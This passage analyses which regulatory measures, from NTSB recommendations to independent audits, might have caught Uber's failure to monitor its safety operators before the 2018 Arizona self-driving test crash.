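A compulsory self-assessment would probably not have exposed the problem with Uber's checks on its operators, because Uber could have truthfully written that it had cameras in its cars and a policy of random checks. Continuing evaluation by NHTSA would have given an official a reason to ask how many checks Uber had made. The answer would have exposed the problem, because Uber could not document the number even for crash investigators. But H-19-48, which recommends this evaluation, does not require anyone to ask that question.

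The NTSB's letter to Arizona does not call for a second evaluation when a company changes its plan after getting a permit. Uber was still using two-person crews when it moved its test cars to the state in December 2016. Experts evaluating an application then might well have approved it, because a co-pilot could report an operator for using a phone. But Uber dropped the co-pilot the following autumn.

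AV STEP's assessor would have had to consider whether Uber's arrangements for human intervention were effective. But Uber had fought California over an ordinary testing permit in 2016, so it seems unlikely to have volunteered for a much more demanding programme.

If J3018 had been binding, Uber would have had to monitor its operators, but no one outside the company would have had to check that it did. A licensing exam would not have helped either, since Rafaela Vasquez had passed Uber's tests. Whistleblower protection might have led Robbie Miller, the manager who emailed Uber's executives five days before the crash, to take his complaints to a regulator earlier. A regulator who investigated them would probably have asked about the cameras.

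A working safety management system, which the NTSB called for in H-19-52, would have required someone at Uber to check that the video reviews were taking place. None of the NTSB's other five recommendations would have made that anyone's job. The system would still have relied on managers to report their own failure and to act on it, even though keeping more cars on the road meant more test miles.

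An independent audit of the recordings would have made an outsider responsible for noticing problems. Vasquez worked alone for 144 days before the crash, so an auditor who visited every three months would have come at least once in that time. The auditor would have asked for the log of video checks, and Uber had no complete log. Arizona could then have stopped the testing, as it did after the crash.
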